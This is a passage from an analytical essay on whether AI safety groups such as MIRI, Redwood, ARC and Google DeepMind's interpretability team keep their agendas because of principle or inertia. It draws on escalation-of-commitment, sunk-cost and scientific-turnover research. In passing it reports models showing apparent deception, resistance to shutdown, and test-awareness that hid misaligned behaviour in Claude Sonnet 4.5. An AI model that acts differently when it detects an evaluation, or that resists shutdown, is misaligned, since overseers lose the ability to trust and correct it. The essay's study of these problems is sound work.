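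The result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's materials into Polish and analyzed the answers of 365 participants, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to the project that had done well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave, even when the results were bad. The sample was large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

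Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left out this step because they thought it confounded escalation with better memory for the material, since people remember what they have explained. But the omission matters more for AI safety than for most applications, because founders of safety organizations often publish long arguments for their agendas. If writing down their reasons is what commits people to a choice, the replication removed the part of the experiment that most resembles the founders' situation.

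Other studies of escalation have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which Staw had found escalation and found none; some participants cut the funds of the division they had chosen. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but it could happen without either. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility. Białek and colleagues also list earlier studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

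People probably escalate their commitment under some conditions, but nobody has established which ones, and the average effect is probably smaller than Staw's figures suggest. This general tendency is too uncertain to show that a group keeps its agenda because of its director's pride, so anyone who claims that needs evidence about that director.

Even a solid laboratory effect would not show that directors of real organizations behave the same way. A student who spends a few minutes on an imaginary company has no colleagues to argue with, no private knowledge of the project and no salary at stake. A director has all of these, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect. Colleagues, for example, may catch a bad argument, or they may depend on the agenda as much as the director does.

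### What people have already paid

Staw's experiment varied responsibility, while research on sunk costs varies how much someone has already spent. In a field study reported in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), a university theater randomly charged sixty season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid the full $15 went to about 4.1 of the five plays, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half.

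In one of their questionnaires, respondents imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to conventional radar when a competitor began selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, about 85% chose to spend the rest of the budget on finishing it. When the company had not yet spent anything on the plane, 17% chose to pay for its development.

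Arkes and Blumer's most important finding for research organizations is that people who had incurred a sunk cost rated the same project as more likely to succeed than people who had not. In the previous section, the group that was right to stay through nine failures relied on a calculation from its own estimates. Arkes and Blumer's respondents did not intend to deceive anyone, but past spending had raised the estimate they would have used in such a calculation. A director can therefore calculate correctly from honest estimates and still keep an agenda because of inertia.

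Later tests with real stakes found smaller or inconsistent effects. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from a general tendency to overvalue what one owns. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants honored sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios and did the reverse when they made actual choices. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes on dislike of waste, reproduced two of three results.

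These experiments are only loosely relevant to AI safety. In the lottery study, one option was better by construction, and most people took it. No AI safety group faces a choice that clear. When nobody can tell which agenda is better, a team can more easily rationalize staying with its own, but staying is also more likely to be right. Attending a play one has paid for is also unlike keeping a team together for five years. Much of a research group's past spending went into things that are still useful, such as code and trained staff, and a sensible director would take them into account.

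Persistence may also earn trust. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which observers put more trust in decision makers who escalated their commitment, and those decision makers did behave in a more trustworthy way. Grantmakers and prospective employees may react in the same way to a director who does not waver. If so, Hannan and Freeman's idea that outsiders reward reliability has some support at the level of a single person. A director would still have this motive to persist after the reasons for the agenda had failed, which makes it a source of inertia, but it does not require the director to be confused about anything.

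### When eminent scientists die

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. The timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the scientist's research area, so it serves as a natural experiment.

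For each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm gathered articles on similar topics, matching their words and subject keywords but not their citations or authors. Azoulay and colleagues treated each set of articles as a subfield and compared 3,076 of them with 31,142 subfields of similar eminent scientists who were still alive. Publication in the two groups followed similar paths before the deaths and diverged afterwards, and the change depended heavily on who wrote the articles.

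| Papers published in the subfield (excluding the star's own) | Change after the star's death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| All authors | +5% (uncertain) |
| Star's former co-authors | −21% |
| Everyone else | +9% |
| Everyone else: least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (uncertain) |
| Everyone else: most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |

The new authors were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on other literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that did cite it did not rise. The effects grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' gain had fully offset the co-authors' decline.

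Azoulay and colleagues examined how the stars had kept outsiders away. The stars cannot have done it by directly controlling money or journals, because in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. More likely, outsiders did not want to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders' papers increased by 13% where the star had been in the more cited half of the sample and by only 4% elsewhere. The star's co-authors also seem to have mattered. Outsiders' papers rose by 14% where few of the co-authors had served on NIH panels and did not rise where many had. The researchers treat this comparison as a correlation because stars were not randomly assigned well-placed co-authors.

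So incumbents influence who enters a field, but it is harder to say whether they hold it back. In the abstract of their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long," and the highly cited papers that followed the deaths support this. But citations measure attention, and the study does not count the work the outsiders would presumably have done had they stayed where they were. The new papers also added ideas without displacing what the stars had believed, by a measure of how far later authors stop citing a paper's predecessors. Azoulay and colleagues also review earlier studies of scientific revolutions, which give little support to the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a new theory.

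The result is hard to apply to AI safety for two reasons. First, the study covers subfields in which hundreds of independent laboratories can publish whatever they like, whereas nobody inside a nonprofit or a company team can take up a rival agenda unless the director hires or permits them. The findings are therefore better evidence about the whole field, for example about whether outsiders avoid a topic that one well-known group dominates, than about how an organization changes its agenda. Second, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields where collaboration is structured differently.

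The other difficulty is that directors of AI safety organizations usually leave by choice. A director may resign because they no longer believe in the agenda or because the board already wants a new one, in which case the change of direction caused the departure. Deaths are informative because their timing rarely depends on the agenda.

### The price of changing direction

Another way to study persistence is to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) did this using NIH grants for topics the agency selects, which it sometimes offers in addition to its usual grants for topics applicants propose. He examined how far each topic was from scientists' earlier work and how much money applicants were offered. Scientists did respond to money, but even a small change of direction took a substantial amount.

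This is good evidence that research directions are hard to change, and unlike the escalation experiments it concerns working scientists and real grants. It does not show why. Suppose a laboratory would move to a new topic for an extra $1 million. Perhaps $900,000 of that would cover equipment, training and the loss of papers it would not write while it learned. Or those costs might be only $200,000, with the rest needed to overcome the staff's attachment to their old topic. The laboratory would submit the same application in both cases, so the application cannot be used to distinguish a specialist with real switching costs from an inert group.

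An observer could learn more by tracking the laboratory's output after it changes agendas. If most of the price reflected real costs, output should dip while the staff retrain, but if most of it reflected reluctance, output should be close to its previous level almost from the start. This test is still flawed, because the laboratories that accept the money are probably the ones that find it easiest to change.

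Myers's scientists were mostly university researchers who choose their own topics and write their own applications. Small AI safety nonprofits also depend on outside grants, so a large funder could try the same thing by offering money for a neglected problem and seeing who applies. A company, by contrast, can simply reassign a team. Switching topics may also be easier in AI safety, where many projects need computers and programming skill more than specialized laboratories, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that their skills carried over well. There is less reason to assume this for mathematical work such as agent foundations.

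### Predictions for AI safety organizations

If escalation of commitment keeps agendas in place, directors who designed an agenda should be slower to cut it than directors who inherited it, given the same disappointing results. The corresponding advice to managers is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organization and found conditional support for it.

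But successors may be less free than this suggests. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants on whether people also persist with something because of what somebody else put into it. Białek and colleagues report that they do, and give the example of people who keep eating a bland cake because another person went to the trouble of baking it. A new director may likewise feel bound to continue a predecessor's decade of work. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, records a mixed outcome for a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether handing over responsibility reduces escalation.

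Principled specialization also predicts that founders will defend an agenda longer than their successors. People found organizations because they believe in an agenda more strongly than most of their colleagues do, so a typical successor will be less convinced even if both judge the evidence honestly. A founder's longer defense of an agenda is therefore weak evidence of inertia. A founder who drops the agenda after a bad result, while still in charge, is stronger evidence of principle. On the illustrative figures used earlier, this multiplies the odds of principle by four, and the true ratio may be higher because escalation should affect founders most.

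The study of scientists' deaths suggests that a research agenda should shift gradually over several years after a change of leader, mainly through people who arrive from elsewhere. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the subfield, and outsiders brought the new ideas. So a nonprofit that replaces its director but keeps the same staff may change very little. Change should be largest where the departing leader was most eminent, and smallest where that leader's associates still control the money.

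To test an organization against this prediction, an observer has to know the order of events. If a director leaves for unrelated reasons and the agenda changes without new evidence, the old agenda probably depended on that person. If the staff had already turned against the agenda and the director left over it, the departure resulted from the group's change of mind. The observer also has to include organizations that have closed. Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that some groups will change their core after a new director arrives and close soon afterwards, so a list of the organizations operating today will make change look rarer and safer than it was.

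## Organizations that changed course and organizations that did not

An organization's history can show what it did after its own leaders lost faith in a plan, which experiments on students cannot. MIRI and Redwood Research have each dropped work that their leaders had chosen and defended. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up its most ambitious goal, while researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic carried on. ARC has narrowed its theory program but not abandoned it.

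### MIRI: one threat model, several agendas

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. When he looked into how to make such a system behave well, which he called the "Friendly AI problem", he decided this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

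By MIRI's own account, its approach has changed several times. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about reasoning well and about risks to humanity's survival. In 2013 it took up agent foundations and tried to give the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start. In 2017 it moved to new research directions that relied heavily on engineering. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting both earlier research programs on a smaller scale, and debating other safety researchers. In 2023 it made policy and communications its top priority.

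MIRI gave two reasons for the 2023 change. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about public persuasion. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader asked the guests for their probability of doom.

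MIRI's main objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. It still thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. A principled group would reason this way. It can justify an agenda with a small chance of success if the alternatives are worse, and it should switch when another plan looks better, even if that plan is also unlikely to succeed.

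MIRI has kept the same threat model throughout. Since 2003 its leaders have held that people are likely to build AI systems smarter than themselves before they know how to align them, and that this would probably end in human extinction. They have pursued at least four main agendas in that time, so MIRI can be an example of inertia only in its threat model.

MIRI's 2020 decision to give up its engineering push is fairly good evidence of principle, because the leaders who made it had started the push three years earlier and were the people most likely to be affected by escalation of commitment. The later turn to policy also meant that MIRI no longer used skills it had hired its staff for. In a dissent that MIRI published with the announcement, one of its researchers argued that research remained its comparative advantage. Its agent foundations team later ended.

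This evidence carries less weight because MIRI had not said in advance what result would make it stop, and it described the failure as its two leaders losing hope. MIRI had also published little of the research, so outsiders cannot check whether the work failed in 2020 or had been failing since 2018.

The threat model is harder to judge because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. MIRI's leaders think most current alignment work is irrelevant to the core difficulties or assumes them away. That work has made today's models better behaved, which has somewhat reassured evhub, but if MIRI's leaders are right, they have no reason to be reassured. However, their view protects the threat model from most of the evidence the field produces. In Lakatos's terms, the threat model is the hard core, and opinions about timing and tactics are the protective belt around it.

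If MIRI's beliefs about the danger respond consistently to evidence, they should be able to move in either direction. Some of its staff became more pessimistic when GPT-4 turned out to be impressive, so a disappointing GPT-4 should have made them somewhat more hopeful. MIRI's record doesn't show whether this is true, because AI capabilities have mostly surprised its staff in one direction. The clearest evidence that its leaders can abandon a basic belief is still Yudkowsky's reversal on intelligence and morality, more than two decades ago. MIRI says that it would discard any "stereotypical" MIRI belief that proved wrong, as it has repeatedly done with strategies.

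The new agenda will also be harder to test than the old one. MIRI already expects its policy work to fail, so it would learn little from failure. Several more years without an international agreement would be about what its leaders predicted.

A principled change by one group can also leave the field worse off. When MIRI made research a lower priority, the field lost its main source of work based on the unusual combination of assumptions that Krakovna valued, even though the decision may have been right for MIRI. One reader of the announcement also feared that MIRI would have little political influence and would mainly discourage people from doing technical research. The portfolio argument partly supports this complaint, but it does not oblige an organization to continue work its leaders no longer believe in.

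### Redwood Research: three agendas in a few years

MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other groups, and often referred job seekers to Redwood, but Redwood has changed agendas much faster than MIRI. It began with adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. It later moved to interpretability and now works on AI control.

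Shlegeris and Greenblatt, two of Redwood's leaders, recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood took up interpretability partly because the work suited the skills of one of its founders. They now think Redwood should not have done it.

Comparative advantage was a respectable motive for this choice. But a group's skills affect where it can make progress, and they are weak evidence of whether that progress would make AI safer. A group that chooses a problem to fit its staff has decided what to work on before looking at the evidence. Inertia usually has this effect on older agendas, but here something similar happened at the start.

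Redwood built a strict test of its own explanations, called causal scrubbing. An explanation of a model's behavior implies that some parts of the computation don't matter and that certain inputs are interchangeable for other parts. The researchers replace the model's internal activity on one input with its activity on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Suppose a model's average error is 1 normally and 5 when researchers scramble the activity completely. If the error after these replacements is 4, the explanation accounts for only a quarter of the difference.

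In late 2022, Redwood's interpretability explanations scored poorly on a measure it had designed, and the organization later moved away from that research. It had not committed in advance to stopping if the scores were low. Still, it was unusual for a young organization to design a measure that could show its main project was failing. A group that mainly wanted to protect the project would have chosen a more lenient one.

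Observers disagree about whether Redwood changed course at the right speed. An outside critique in 2023 questioned whether its research output justified its funding. One reply was that Redwood had been too slow to abandon approaches that were not working. That is a charge of inertia, even though Redwood has changed its agenda more often than any other organization in this group. Yet Shlegeris and Greenblatt also think they may have overcorrected after the interpretability work. If both views are right, Redwood stayed too long with failing approaches and then reacted too strongly, which may have led it to drop good work as well as bad.

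Redwood's threat model has changed less than its agenda, though its leaders worry about much more than the agenda covers. Greenblatt puts the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35%, and the probability of some catastrophic failure during AI development, including a takeover, at about 50%. Shlegeris adds that takeover risk accounts for only part of his uncertainty about how well the future will go. He considers several other problems about as large or larger, such as a small group of people seizing power, or humanity keeping control and then making terrible choices. Redwood works on takeover risk, which is consistent with specialization as long as others work on the remaining problems.

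Shlegeris also describes a social pressure that could keep a threat model in place. He thinks some people in his community treat concern about AI takeover as a "purity test", so that someone who worries more about power-hungry humans seems less serious. This is one insider's unmeasured impression. If he is right, the pressure would affect the whole field, and an organization could keep its public threat model after its members' private views had changed.

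### Interpretability: the same results, different conclusions

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, a bigger change than its earlier retreat from sparse autoencoders. Its projects now start from a concrete safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that tracks progress toward the goal, and try the simplest methods first.

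The team gave two main reasons. The first was that recent models behave in ways worth studying directly, including apparent deception and resistance to being shut down. The second was that progress toward full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. In 2024 the researchers had worked to improve sparse autoencoders on standard measures, such as how closely the reconstructed activity matched the original, without knowing how a given amount of error affected the tool's usefulness. The error shrank but never looked likely to disappear.

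The Google DeepMind researchers' main example came from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When a team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The Google DeepMind researchers say that a year earlier they would have expected sparse autoencoders to make this problem easier, but the autoencoders did no better than this method.

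A few days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself and not for the company's interpretability team, published a defense of the ambitious goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Printing a few values while a program runs gives only a partial and often misleading picture. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

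Both sides accept most of the same facts and draw different conclusions from them.

| Shared observation | Google DeepMind team | Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Current explanations are very incomplete | Partial understanding has already been useful | Partial methods may break without warning |
| Strict measures give poor scores | Judge methods by how well they do on tasks | The low scores leave room for measurable progress |
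| Future systems may differ from today's | The first dangerous ones will probably resemble today's | Deep understanding is what will carry over |
| Full understanding may be impossible | Make it one bet among several | Its payoff justifies a large bet |

The second row connects this dispute to Redwood. Gao writes that the strongest measures the field can devise give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing technique, so researchers must start with weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. He considers full causal scrubbing one of the standards to aim for. Redwood's leaders came to regret their work after their explanations did badly on a test of this kind, while Gao treats similar scores as a starting point.

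Gao can also point to improvement. A 2022 study from Redwood's interpretability work traced how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. It found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and passed a slightly stricter test. But his team trained new models that are easier to understand, whereas the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that his team could extend its techniques to existing models.

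One reader of Gao's defense argued that the ambitious goal can't be stated coherently. The reader said that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question about it with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the reader questioned why it should be called ambitious. The same reader wanted the field to pursue most of these agendas, and thought the two sides might not differ much about what to do.

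Another reader thought the disagreement was about the meaning of "promising", a word he would use for work that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. The Google DeepMind researchers want their work to pay off within about ten years and particularly value work that would pay off within two to five, because they take seriously the possibility that powerful AI will arrive that soon. Two groups can therefore agree about every experiment so far and still disagree about whether to continue, because one expects to have less time.

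Unfamiliarity with each other's evidence probably does not explain why the groups reached different conclusions, since Google DeepMind's Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's defense and Lindsey read drafts of both documents. But the groups had different stakes: Gao's best evidence is his own team's work, Anthropic has made interpretability part of its identity, and the Google DeepMind team works at a company that might prefer research it can use.

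The team anticipated this suspicion and addressed whether it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. It answered that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies had argued for the same approach. The denial is weak evidence, since a team under pressure would say the same. The outside support is stronger evidence, because Google has no power over those people. One of them was Redwood's Shlegeris, and the team thanked him and Greenblatt for having made some of these points first. Since Redwood's thinking influenced the change at Google DeepMind, the two organizations' changes are not independent judgments of interpretability.

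A group can also change course to conform to the people around it. One critic of the announcement doubted its style of reasoning, which emphasized impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years. He wrote that Darwin could not have predicted what understanding evolution would do for the world, and might never have begun if he had considered only plans with a ten-year payoff. The critic suspected that the effective altruism movement had taught a generation of safety researchers to think this way. If he is right, the change at Google DeepMind had a social cause as well as a scientific one, and the factor of four assigned to a change of course in the earlier figures is too high.

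The change at Google DeepMind is more informative than the decisions to continue elsewhere. Nanda's team gave up a goal it had pursued for years and described its own tactics in 2024 as significantly mistaken. Gao and Anthropic have taken the position anyone would expect from people with their investments, but a principled researcher who reads the evidence as Gao does would take the same position.

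Anthropic's continued program is also hard to place on one side. Lindsey's team produced the Google DeepMind researchers' favorite example of practical work, though the team follows its curiosity more freely than they recommend and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Other Anthropic research addresses broader questions. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's accompanying summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains that people can describe, control and reason with only a small part of what their brains do. The paper's title makes a parallel claim that the representations a language model can put into words form a shared workspace.

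Anthropic's leaders hoped for this kind of general finding about how models are organized when they increased their commitment to the research. As long as such findings keep coming, Anthropic's persistence is weak evidence about inertia. It would be stronger evidence if the findings stopped, or if they continued but none made models safer.

### ARC: a falsifiable bet

ARC's theory program has the same long-term aim as ambitious interpretability, but it uses different methods and has a more explicit account of how it could fail. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the program into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have often been surprised by an experiment, such as a search procedure that works 99% of the time when it should work 1% of the time, and in nearly every case they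 have eventually understood why. The second bet, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than producing the network by training, so that a computer could search for explanations much as it now searches for good networks.

ARC made this testable by comparing its methods with random sampling, which works badly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some mechanistic method, which works from the network's internal structure, can estimate quantities such as the rate of these failures at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, covers typical networks with random weights.

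ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the rule with an arithmetic problem. Give each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average. Suppose that in a sample of a thousand numbers, 520 have the value +1 and 480 have −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the rest of the billion look like the thousand. The mechanistic method starts from an argument that the two values should balance and corrects only for the numbers examined, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. If the argument about balance were wrong,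 the estimate could be terrible, and ARC would have to find the structure that the argument had missed.

ARC hopes to eventually train models against a reliable estimate of how often they would cause a catastrophe. The same researcher lists what this would require and how far ARC has come on each requirement.

| What ARC needs | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimates that beat sampling for networks with random weights | Works for a simple type of network; under extension to others |
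| A way to find the structure that training adds and use it in the estimates | No nontrivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real data instead of tidy mathematical inputs | Little work so far, though the questions are now better defined |
| A definition of the behavior to aim for | The most neglected part; ARC cannot test methods for years |
| A way to detect good-looking outputs that have bad causes (optional) | Mostly on hold; nobody has stated the idea precisely |

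The first row is progress in Lakatos's sense. ARC proposed a principle and then found methods that satisfied it in cases where nobody had such methods before. ARC also opened a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks, so outsiders can check this part of the work. A group that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do that. But the contest covers only the part of the program that already works.

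Whether the program matters for safety depends on the second row, because the networks that could cause a catastrophe are trained ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that good simple examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag", but does not specify how long failure must continue. The Google DeepMind team recommends a more definite rule for single projects, under which researchers who reach the end of their allotted time without a way to validate their findings may extend it once.

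Christiano gives some firmer tests. He says ARC is prepared to give up any method that does not scale as well as training does. ARC has also assembled a set of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, and he says explaining them would be a huge milestone that ARC cannot yet reach. Current frontier models have trillions of parameters. If ARC's bet is failing, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know by about the summer of 2027.

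The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has retreated to easier problems as well as set clearer goals. Its researchers earlier studied how to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from language models. According to a talk summary in *Low probability estimation*, methods that looked inside the model beat simple sampling, and the team then moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights. A critic could call this a withdrawal from the systems that matter, but ARC says the narrower question made research faster. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of the change by a researcher who first worked at ARC as an intern in 2022, describes ARC's progress in 2025 as the fastest he had seen.

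Both descriptions may be accurate. Scientists often solve simple cases first, but a group in trouble may find that simple cases are the only ones it can solve. The test is whether ARC applies its methods to trained networks again. If by the end of 2027 it has still succeeded only on networks with random weights, the critic's description will seem more accurate.

ARC also offers a weak natural experiment of the kind used in the study of eminent scientists. Christiano founded ARC, then went to work for the US government. He evaluated advanced AI models at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that he would join its board. ARC narrowed its agenda in 2025, before he returned as executive director, and he kept the new version. So the program does not seem to have depended on its founder being in charge, or on keeping his original formulation.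 But he continued to collaborate with ARC's researchers on some of the work, and the people who stayed believed in it.

An outsider should also examine the numbers Christiano uses to justify continuing. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% of its current size, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and that few similar projects offer as much. This estimate depends on the 10% chance he gives ARC of reaching its most ambitious goals, on how much success would help, and on how much of that success would happen without ARC. The experiments on sunk costs suggest that a founder is badly placed to judge all three. Christiano shows some awareness of this. He calls his preference for ARC over other forms of ambitious interpretability "biased" and says he understands why others choose more practical work.

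Some doubts about ARC do not depend on its mathematics. A reader of Christiano's announcement argued that a complete explanation of a model's computation would not tell anyone which differences matter for alignment. Whether an assistant has served a person's intentions depends on what the person meant, what they mistakenly believed and whom the action affects, and those facts are not inside the model. ARC's own researcher concedes that this question is the most neglected part of the agenda. It would remain open even if both of ARC's bets succeeded, so ARC could pass its own tests and still be far from a method that makes AI safe.

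ARC plans to grow rapidly before it knows whether its main idea works, though it may find out soon. Christiano is hiring a chief of staff and a lead for automating the research, and intends to recruit more researchers within months. If he is right about the value of the work, he should expand now, because the chance will not last. But expansion also means that more jobs will depend on the agenda, which would make it harder to stop if the idea fails. ARC could guard against this by telling new employees what they would do next if that happens.

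### Selected cases and retrospective reasons

All of these organizations have written at length about themselves, which is unusual. Suppose fifty groups get bad results, and twenty change course while thirty carry on. If half of those that change publish an explanation, but only a tenth of those that carry on do, readers will find ten accounts of change and three of persistence. They will think that 77% of groups change course after bad results, when the true figure is 40%.

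The bias can also run the other way. A longtime skeptic of interpretability thanked Nanda for publicly announcing his team's change because "Most people pivot quietly." A group that drops a project without saying so but keeps its name and mission statement looks more persistent than it is. The sample also omits groups that closed after a bad result, and nobody knows how many there were. A reader therefore cannot estimate how common inertia is in AI safety from MIRI, Redwood, Google DeepMind and ARC.

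Leaders also explain their decisions after they know how things turned out. Shlegeris and Greenblatt judged Redwood's interpretability work after they had found an agenda they liked better. If the new agenda had disappointed them, they might remember interpretability more kindly. Their self-criticism is still more believable than self-praise, but it describes their current view, and judging whether inertia was at work requires knowing what they thought in 2022.

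The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge this problem. They list what led them to change, then add that they now have a stronger argument, which is that their new approach seems to be working. They could not have made that argument before they tried it. Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, begins with case studies that had influenced him. The written announcement opens with the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the team explains in a footnote that its beliefs really come from lessons accumulated over many projects. Opening with a vivid example may make the decision easier to understand while obscuring how the team reached it.

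Statements made at the time are harder to reshape in hindsight. More than two years before MIRI had policy work to replace its research push, Soares wrote that the push had largely failed, so he cannot have been revising the history to make the new agenda look inevitable. Before the result was known, Christiano also described how ARC could fail, so if the bet fails, anyone can compare what ARC does with what he wrote.

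## Staff departures

Staff departures can be independent evidence about whether the reasons for an organization's agenda still hold. Leaders write most of what outsiders read about its decisions, and people who leave have less reason to defend the agenda. David Matolcsi's departure from ARC, for example, is good evidence because he doubted its agenda when he left. But people also leave for reasons unrelated to research, and most do not explain why they left.

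### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organization goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to fix the problem, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to choose voice.

Departures can also weaken dissent within an organization. Hirschman described situations in which the members who care most about quality leave and those who remain object less. If the researchers who first notice that an agenda is failing are also the first to leave, their director will hear fewer objections. Their departures may then cause inertia, even if they are poor evidence that the organization was already inert.

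Loyalty can delay complaints too. Hirschman argued that immigrants to the United States had sacrificed so much to get there that they put off admitting any doubts about it. A researcher who spent years learning an unusual kind of mathematics to join a small institute has also made a large sacrifice, so silence among the staff who remain doesn't prove that they agree.

Some people leave as a form of protest. Hirschman contrasted emigrants who had no intention of improving the countries they left with the hippies of his time, whose withdrawal was so conspicuous that it came close to protest. Public resignations from AI companies resemble the hippies' withdrawal, and they get most of the press coverage. When staff leave quietly, outsiders seldom learn why.

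A person who leaves an AI safety group may be rejecting any of five things.

| What the leaver rejects | Typical complaint | Bears on whether the agenda's reasons still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The catastrophe is less likely than the group assumes, or would happen differently | Yes |
| Agenda | The danger is real, but this research will not reduce it | Yes |
| Management | The director is disorganized or unfair | No |
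| Pay | Another employer offers more | No |
| Employer's conduct | The company takes risks it should not take | No |

A departing employee's complaint about management matters here only if the complaint is that managers ignored objections to the research agenda, which makes it partly a complaint about the agenda. An employee who rejects the agenda may be wrong about it, so to judge whether the organization is inert, an outsider also has to know how it responded to the employee's argument.

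### How agreement can rise when nobody changes their mind

Suppose an organization has 20 researchers and half of them doubt its agenda. Over the next two years, six doubters and one believer leave. Nine of the remaining 13 people believe in the agenda, so agreement has risen from 50% to 69% although nobody has changed their mind. If nobody had left and four doubters had been persuaded, agreement would have risen to 70%. An outsider who sees only the percentages can't tell whether doubters left or were persuaded, and staff polls have the same problem.

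Hiring can push the figure higher, because an agenda attracts applicants who already like it. If the director fills the seven vacancies and six of the new researchers believe in the agenda, agreement rises to 75%.

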